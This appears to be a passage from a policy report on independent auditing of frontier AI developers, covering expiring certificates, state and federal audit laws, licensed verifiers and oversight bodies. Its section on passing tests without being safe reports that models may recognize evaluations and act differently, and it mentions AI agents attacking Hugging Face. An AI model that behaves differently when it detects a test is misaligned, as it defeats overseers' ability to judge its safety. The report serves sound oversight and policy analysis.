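Brundage and colleagues propose expiring certificates that would each list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and the safety settings. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, like management and safety culture, once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor settings automatically. Similarly, in aviation, a company that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply for an amended approval.

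Deciding which changes should cancel a certificate is hard. If every adjustment does, developers will spend their time renewing certificates and customers will stop taking notice. If only a new model does, the filters could weaken for months while the certificate stays valid. The field has not agreed on a threshold. Expiry also doesn't correct an audit that was wrong from the start. Anthropic's contractor platforms had lacked filters since the company first deployed models with filters, so there was no later change to detect.

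### Passing the test without being safe

Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company that designed its product to pass a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of fitting diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The emission controls worked properly during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The European Union later added road tests to its rules.

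An AI developer could do something similar by training a model on the auditor's questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep their tests private, run them where the developer can't watch, and confirm that the audited model is the one on sale. They also suggest putting marked text in the tests so that anyone can later check whether a model was trained on them. METR puts such a marker in its published reviews.

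Contamination can also happen by accident. Anthropic had a Claude model review a draft of its August risk report, and the model pointed out that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data, The Next Web reported.

An AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to detect emissions tests. In its October 2025 review, METR argued that Opus 4 might recognize tests without showing it in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule this out. METR recommended measuring directly how well models tell tests from real use, including after extra training to make them better at it. Auditors can also study a model's internal calculations, or compare its behavior in tests with records of its ordinary work.

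Those records are the nearest thing to a road test, but while a car inspector can measure the exhaust on any drive, an auditor cannot give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and see whether the model takes it. The auditor has to look for lesser misconduct and judge what that implies.

### Criteria that turn into a checklist

Once a measure becomes a target, people work toward the measure and it stops being very informative, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. If a standard required 1,000 hours of attacks on a filter, a developer could meet it with 1,000 hours of weak attacks. Standards also tend to take years to change, while AI models can change greatly within months, so an auditor might spend its time checking for outdated dangers.

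Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit and leave the methods open. Auditors could choose their own measures, widen their inquiry when something looked wrong, and set aside time for unscripted attacks. This flexibility makes audits harder to compare and makes it easier for a company to look for an auditor who interprets the goals leniently. One way to detect this is to give several auditors the same evidence and compare their conclusions.

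They also propose that auditors write down their questions and pass marks before seeing any results. Under that rule, someone would have had to decide before Anthropic's survey how many of the 16 employees needed to answer "likely" for the company to stop calling the risk very low.

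## Laws that require audits and license auditors

So far, most outside checks on AI developers have run on terms that the developers agreed to and could withdraw. Legislators have begun to set some of those terms by law. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors, and California passed two laws that regulate the auditors. None of these laws has produced an audit yet, and the Illinois requirement does not start until 2028.

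### The enacted laws compared

California, New York and Illinois based their frontier AI laws on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must publish a safety policy, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. It must cover catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

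| Law | Who it covers | Outside check | Who picks and approves the checker | Access and publication | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers | None required | No rule | Developer publishes its framework and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers | None required | No rule | Similar to California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
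| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Yearly compliance audit | Developer picks; nobody approves | Auditor sees necessary materials; public sees a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want the state's IVO designation | None required | Client picks; state designates | IVO reports yearly on its methods | Loss of designation | State criteria due by January 2028 |
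| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check AI compliance with state law | None required | Client picks; auditor must register | Report goes to the client | Removal from the register | January 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Commission may evaluate a model; a voluntary code adds outside evaluation | Commission appoints its own experts; under the code, the provider picks | Commission can demand access to the model | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

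Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study IVO licensing and recommend a bill, which legislators could take up in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

California's SB 53 follows a "trust but verify" approach. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the means to verify their claims. The trust part is much more developed than the verification part. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but the state has to find out about the breach first, and SB 53 does not provide for inspections. Ziosi accepts that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. New York's law has the same gap.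 Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts such disclosure laws with the Illinois law, which adds independent verification.

### What an Illinois audit will cover

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

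The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its section on frameworks and disclosure. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, which must address ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The section sets no minimum safeguard for any of these subjects, so a developer with a weak framework can pass the audit. A developer can also loosen its framework between audits, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

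Incident reporting falls under a different section, so the audit does not have to cover it. Loss of control over a model is also reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest" or mention consulting work or later jobs. Whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, for example, might depend on whether their joint business group gives either company a financial interest in the other. The state does not approve auditors. They must have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet written such standards for frontier AI in enough detail.

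Auditors can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The Act does not expressly mention interviews with staff or tests of the model, which were important in METR's work. It also provides no procedure for settling disputes over access. Refusing an auditor's request is not on its list of punishable violations, although a court might treat a serious refusal as a failure to have an audit at all.

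Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. The auditor has no stated right to dispute redactions, although METR has that right at Anthropic. State officials also receive the redacted version, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important evidence.

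Only the attorney general can sue. Breaking the framework is a violation, and although an adverse audit is not one in itself, the audit report could supply the evidence for a case. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is 0.6% of yearly revenue for a company just above the threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The state cannot use the Act to stop a release, and the Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

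Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have registered with the state, and anyone will be able to check whether each has published a report. A developer will therefore be unable to drop out of an Illinois audit unnoticed, which was possible in METR's 2026 study.

### California's rules for auditors

California has taken nearly the opposite approach. It regulates auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one.

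The first of its two laws, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating auditors as IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of the client's control. It must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO, and designating one does not mean the state endorses any AI system.

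From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors who check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law to join a public register. To register, an auditor must pay a fee, list its standards, describe its methods and explain the basis for any claims about their accuracy, but the state does not test whether the methods work.

The independence rules are tighter than those in Illinois. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must turn down an audit if any financial, business or employment relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. It may not audit a system it helped design. No one working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the client during it, or have held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterward. Legislators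 dropped that rule, so an auditor can now accept a job there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules instead.

AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe any gaps in the evidence or access, which Illinois does not expressly require. But the auditor only has to give the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

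The Illinois and California laws would work better together. An auditor on California's register could carry out the audits Illinois requires, and California's independence rules would probably apply to that auditor's work if it also checked compliance with California law. But Illinois audits will begin during 2028, when neither state will have a register.

### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act gives a public authority more direct power than any of the state laws. It applies to general-purpose models, and providers of those that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

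Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself if the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can then order the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. A company that refuses access can also be fined. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

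The EU AI Act lets the European Commission inspect AI models but doesn't require it to inspect every model on a schedule. The regular outside checks come from the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements but can do so in another way.

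Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while only a few hundred people do this work full time. Signatories that use it must allow for the extra uncertainty in their own assessment.

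The Code also covers evaluation more than auditing, so an outside tester could miss a gap like Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms. The Commission could investigate such a gap, but it would first need a reason to do so.

### The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though supporters could then reintroduce it.

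The bill would combine the Illinois audit with licensed verifiers. The table draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size over the previous three years | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| What the outsider checks | Whether the developer follows its own framework | The same, plus whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
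| How often | Yearly | Yearly audit; continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |
| Who does it | Any competent auditor the developer hires | For the assessment, a licensed IVO the developer hires |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
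| Start | One year after enactment | One year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its license |

Because the federal audit requirement would count spending as well as revenue, it would cover companies that Illinois exempts, such as a start-up that earned $100 million a year and spent $2 billion on AI. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so auditors would no longer check a company only against rules it wrote itself.

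An IVO would have to judge whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would therefore have to assess the model's benefits as well as whether its safeguards work, so two IVOs could agree on all the technical evidence and still disagree. For example, one might approve the safeguards because it expects the model to speed up cancer research, while another that doubts this might reject them.

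The bill addresses several weaknesses of voluntary arrangements. IVOs could see records and systems and talk to staff, and their reports would have to describe any important limits on access. Federal and state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad. An IVO that learned an earlier finding no longer held would have seven days to tell the government. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model or use of it, and a company that defied the order would face fines of up to $10 million a day.

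If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, developers could probably wait until 2029 to hire an IVO. The licensing rules would be due around the end of 2027, the Under Secretary would then have to approve an IVO, and developers would have another year to hire one. If no IVO got a license, the assessments would never begin.

The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers for disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. Congress could replace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. California's register might survive, because it places duties on auditors, not developers.

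OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers at a roundtable that the company backed the bill's requirement for independent assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. A spokesperson said the company had not endorsed the whole bill, and its support for assessment does not show whether it accepts the bill's emergency orders, fines or exact terms of access.

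### How licensed private verifiers would work

The IVO proposals grew out of an idea called regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out in 2023. Under ordinary regulation, officials write detailed rules and inspect companies themselves. In a regulatory market, the government would set the goals and private bodies would work out how to meet them:

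1. The government decides what outcome the public wants, such as a very low chance that a model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon.
2. Private bodies propose their own tests and requirements, and the government licenses those whose plans look good enough.
3. Each developer chooses a licensed body, pays it and follows its requirements.
4. The government checks whether the goals are being met and withdraws the license of any body that fails.

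Hadfield's version makes the third step compulsory, and Scholl notes that Hadfield and Clark would let the private regulator impose real penalties on a developer. According to AI Frontiers, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a related scheme, which he compared to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. In Fathom's version, certification is voluntary, and certified developers get some protection from lawsuits over harm their AI caused. The IVO can penalize a developer only by refusing the certificate, which would also lose the IVO a client.

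Supporters of using private bodies argue that they know more about AI than legislators do and can change their methods faster. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. If Congress had required a particular test in 2024, developers might still have to run it long after every new model could pass it.

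### Whether competition would favor lenient verifiers

Keller Scholl, a policy researcher, objects that IVOs would compete on speed and low cost, like other auditors whose clients choose them. Every licensed IVO could issue the same certificate, so those that survived would do the minimum needed to keep their licenses. Scholl points to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which the government also recognized.

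Customers might not push AI developers to choose strict verifiers. People who buy a building usually want it to meet a strict fire code because they will be inside it. But some AI buyers might see a lenient verifier as a good sign, because the developer can spend more on features and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product.

The threat of losing a license may not be enough either. Suppose a license is worth $50 million to an IVO in future profits, and being lenient with developers would bring in another $5 million a year. Leniency is profitable unless it raises the yearly chance of losing the license by at least 10 percentage points (5 ÷ 50). If the government acts only after a catastrophe, the added risk will almost certainly be smaller. Governments may also hesitate to close a large IVO when there are few others. Scholl says officials have deliberately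 avoided putting big accounting firms out of business for this reason, and that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

Supporters reply that licensing would keep verifiers from competing by letting their standards fall below a public minimum. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it. The Under Secretary could do this before anyone was hurt if the government re-examined enough models to notice the problem. Fathom welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Freedman and Hadfield expect that market to draw engineers and security researchers out of the AI companies and, in time, to give insurers evidence they can use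 to price the risk. Insurers would have reason to prefer strict IVOs, which could offset developers' preference for lenient ones.

However, the same bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so carelessness would not be enough. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the bill's protection would leave license revocation as the main penalty for a careless IVO.

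The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their IVOs. The government could instead assign IVOs at random, so that a developer could not pick the most lenient. Scholl thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The experiment in Gujarat suggests otherwise, because auditors assigned at random could still compete for the accuracy bonus. An AI regulator could similarly give more assignments to IVOs whose findings were confirmed when someone else repeated the work.

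### Compulsory certification and protection from lawsuits

If certification is voluntary, the developers most in need of a check are the least likely to want one, because they would have to change their practices first, while careful companies can get a certificate at little expense. Customers could learn something from a missing certificate, but only if they cared whether a developer had one. Legal protection is meant to persuade more companies to join, and it has to be generous enough to outweigh the cost and embarrassment of being examined.

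Generous legal protection for certified developers can weaken their incentive to take precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs $6 million and would prevent $10 million of expected harm to outsiders. A developer that has to pay for all of that harm will buy the safeguard. If a certificate halves what the developer expects to pay in court, the safeguard saves it only $5 million, so it will not buy the safeguard unless the IVO requires it. The protection therefore does the least damage where the IVO's requirements are complete, but in a field as new as frontier AI, they will have gaps.

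A law that makes audits compulsory does not need to offer developers immunity in return. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an IVO without giving them immunity. They would have to choose from the IVOs the government has licensed, so leniency among those IVOs, or a shortage of them, would affect the whole industry.

Legislators have considered giving audited developers different degrees of legal protection. An early version of SB 813 would have created a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A person injured by the model would have needed evidence to overcome that presumption. The version that became law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so the developer can show the jury its audit, and the victim can argue that the auditor missed the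 danger.

According to AI Frontiers, a law Connecticut enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for a pilot lasting several years, and their certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them.

How much any of these shields matters depends on what the IVO examined. A certificate that covers only biological safeguards should not protect a developer whose agents broke into a company's computers. A court would also need to know whether the developer had changed the model since the examination and whether it had told the IVO everything. Developers would have a reason to be candid if they lost the shield for hiding evidence. If they needed only a valid certificate to keep it, the law would reward them for withholding evidence from the IVO.

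## Who checks the auditors and acts on their findings

A law can require audits and license auditors without establishing who will catch careless audits or what will happen to a developer after a bad report. American accounting has more than 20 years of experience checking auditors, with mixed results. Nuclear power and aviation are better guides to acting on a bad report.

### How the accounting oversight board works

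Until 2002 American accounting firms checked one another. Even the largest firms had a review only every three years, and the profession paid for the system. After Enron collapsed, Congress replaced these peer reviews with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms and disciplines those that break the rules, according to the SEC (2026).

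PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms every three years. They pick some finished audits and check whether the auditor did enough work to support its opinion. According to *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015), a firm can respond when inspectors find a deficiency. If its response is unsatisfactory, the deficiency goes into a public report that does not name the client. The firm must then do more work on that audit and correct its methods in later ones. The PCAOB keeps criticism of a firm's overall quality control confidential if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

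Company directors use the public reports. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and they said that trends in deficiencies helped them compare their auditor with its competitors, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

### Whether inspections improved audits

Gipper and colleagues measured how much investors trusted company accounts. When a company announces profits above or below analysts' forecasts, its share price should move further if investors believe the numbers. After the PCAOB began inspecting the large American auditors, the price response to a given surprise rose by almost 20% compared with foreign companies on American exchanges, whose auditors it was not yet inspecting.

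Other reforms after Enron might have caused some of this increase, so Gipper and colleagues also studied small auditors, whose first inspections the PCAOB spread over three years. They found a similar effect as each group was inspected. The study shows what investors believed, which is not quite the same as better auditing, and it does not compare the benefit of inspections with their cost. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the PCAOB, which did not fund the study.

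The PCAOB is supposed to inspect foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared the auditors it could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began, and the same pattern appeared even where auditors already had a local regulator. The comparison does not prove that inspections caused the improvement, because countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways.

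### The campaign against the PCAOB

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have defunded the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee said the merger would save about $771 million over ten years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the plan changed policy rather than the budget and so needed 60 votes, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*.

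The PCAOB survived, but the SEC can weaken it without a vote in Congress:

- The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and its chair's pay by 52%, according to an SEC (2026) statement. Most of the money comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers.
- In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three new members. The new leadership is reconsidering how inspections work and which parts of a delayed quality-control standard are unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).
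- In March the SEC began hiring for its own group to pursue auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggested that the group might take over the PCAOB's role as the main enforcer.

The argument for moving enforcement from the PCAOB to the SEC is reasonable. By law, the PCAOB must keep a case confidential until it ends, so accounting firms have a reason to drag cases out, and the SEC's chief accountant says they do. But the SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026, the fewest since 1991, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026).

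The PCAOB's own enforcement actions also fell in 2025, and in August 2026 it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But on November 10 it created five specialized enforcement units, including one called the Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

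### An auditor of auditors for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards, but the nonprofit could change its methods as quickly as a private organization. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how many audits take place and how good they are.

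One objection is that AI auditors do too few audits for anyone to judge them reliably. Suppose a careful auditor gets one audit in ten badly wrong, a careless one gets three in ten wrong, and each does four a year. An inspector who re-examined a year's audits would find no fault with the careless auditor 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and would find at least one bad audit by the careful auditor 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Testing auditors on safeguards with planted defects would produce more data, but it would not show how they behave under pressure from a client.

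The inspectors would also have to come from the few hundred people who can do this work, so hiring them would leave fewer to do audits. PCAOB inspectors read the auditor's working papers, but the Illinois law lets a developer forbid its auditor to take notes. So an oversight body for AI would need a rule that auditors keep records, perhaps in a secure room at the developer's offices, and a right to read them there.

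Another objection is that officials who control a body's budget and appointments can weaken it without abolishing it, as the PCAOB's recent history suggests. Funding the body through a fee set by law and staggering its leaders' terms would make this harder. Even so, a small body that published a list of every audit, including those that ended early, would give outsiders information they cannot get now.

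### What can follow a bad report

The table lists the possible consequences for a developer, from mildest to strongest.

| Consequence | What it can achieve | Whether it exists for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to managers | They can fix the problem before attackers learn of it | Yes, by agreement; METR gave OpenAI one after the Hugging Face attack |
| Report to the board | Directors hear the finding without managers softening it | Only if the developer arranges it |
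| Publication | Customers, investors and legislators can react | Yes, on terms the developer accepts; Illinois will require a redacted report on each audit from 2028 |
| Notice to a regulator | Officials can investigate | Not yet for audits; Illinois officials will receive the redacted reports |
| Fine | Breaking the rules costs money | Yes in California and the European Union, for breaking legal duties |
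| Restriction | The developer must limit who uses the model, or how | The European Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU |
| Halt | The developer must withdraw the model or stop work on it | The Commission can order a model off the EU market; the California, New York and Illinois laws include no such power |

No AI developer currently faces an automatic penalty for a bad audit. The strongest powers in the table also apply to models on the market, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

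The White House accord of September 2026 adds a form of internal reporting. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee should meet by January 31, 2027, to judge whether they are keeping the agreement. The government has not said how it will monitor the companies.

An overseer needs several of these options. A developer can ignore an overseer that can only write private reports. One that can only order a halt will hesitate to act short of an emergency, much as OpenAI's board in 2023 had few options between asking questions and dismissing the chief executive. An overseer with both powers can start with a private report, which the developer has reason to take seriously because a halt could follow.

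### How a regulator strengthens private review in the nuclear industry

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant and grades it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who do not want to look bad in front of one another. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

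INPO cannot fine or close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how this mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the two top executives left in 1988. INPO's judgment had changed little, but the directors now had an idle plant and needed the NRC's approval to restart it.

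AI developers could set up a similar institute, and METR already writes private reports for some of them. However, they have no equivalent of the NRC. Nuclear companies also had little reason to hide good safety practices from one another, because most sold electricity in separate regions and a serious accident at one plant could have threatened them all. An accident could hurt all AI developers too, but they compete for the same customers and guard their methods.

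Two overseers can still miss the same problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. INPO's reviewers and the NRC's resident inspectors had both missed it.

### Finding the cause without assigning blame

The FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots who report their mistakes does not cover accidents. After an accident, aviation encourages candor by having one body find the cause and others decide on penalties. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and can demand evidence, but it cannot fine an airline or ground a plane. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to any safety recommendation the NTSB addresses to it. By law, people suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's report as evidence, but they can gather the underlying facts themselves.

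The NTSB relies on the airline and manufacturer to help collect facts because they know the aircraft best, but it keeps them out of the final analysis. It does not allow lawyers or insurers to take part.

METR's investigation at OpenAI had a similar purpose, but OpenAI had a large say in its scope and evidence. An AI accident board could set its own scope and demand records, and it would not depend on the developer inviting it back.

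Separation would not make everyone candid, because a developer's staff might still worry that prosecutors would find the same transcripts. The board would also need to hear about incidents promptly. In October 2026 the British government said it was looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that the duty to report might fall only on victims such as hospitals and power companies, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A hospital would know that someone had broken into its systems but might not know that an AI agent was responsible.

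### The American and British institutes

The governments with the most experience testing frontier models have given their testers no power over developers. The American body was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The table compares it with Britain's AI Security Institute.

| | CAISSI | AI Security Institute |
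|---|---|---|
| Power to demand access or stop a release | None | None |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Staff | Small, with recent departures and no permanent director | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary; again includes major US models before release |

The funding figures come from the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, which also reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute now runs CAISSI as well. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people for a year and leave nothing for computing.

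CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, but former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. The administration was also planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters say that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money, while critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings to please the industry. It is hard to tell which is happening because CAISSI has been silent.

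Congress could establish CAISSI in law and authorize its funding. A House committee advanced a bill to do both in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

Britain's institute has more money, but a House of Commons committee concluded that expertise was not enough. The committee wants a separate regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. Aviation separates investigators from enforcers in a similar way, and this separation might help the institute keep developers' cooperation. But developers might share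 less if they knew the institute's evidence could lead the regulator to block a release.

### Which tasks a government should do itself

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe or poorly understood, the evidence was sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry. Private auditors did more where there were many companies or products to check and the tests were routine, as with radio devices.

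Applied to AI, this pattern suggests that governments should carry out or commission the tests that need deep access to a model and concern critical risks, such as the risk that it could help someone build a biological weapon. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's management, most of its security and its scores on standard tests. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this work, because a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. A center with 40 people could examine about three threats at a time.

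The comparison shows how existing regimes divide the work, but it doesn't show whether that division makes anyone safer. Some of its measures are crude, such as using the number of news search results to measure public concern about a risk. The staffing estimate is rough and scaled to an American industry with $25 billion in revenue.

The case for public testers also assumes that they are independent. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies highly on independence because the public can scrutinize them, but outsiders can't scrutinize tests that a government doesn't disclose. Some results on biological weapons must stay secret, but a public tester could still state which models it examined, how long it spent on them, and whether the developer fixed the problems it found.

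## When oversight bodies lack power, staff or consequences

A weak institution cannot do its job because it lacks the necessary authority, staff, information or sanctions. A captured institution may have all four but be unwilling to use them against the companies it oversees. The two need different remedies. Doubling the budget of a weak inspector will probably improve its inspections, but a captured inspector may only use the money to produce more reports that favor the companies.

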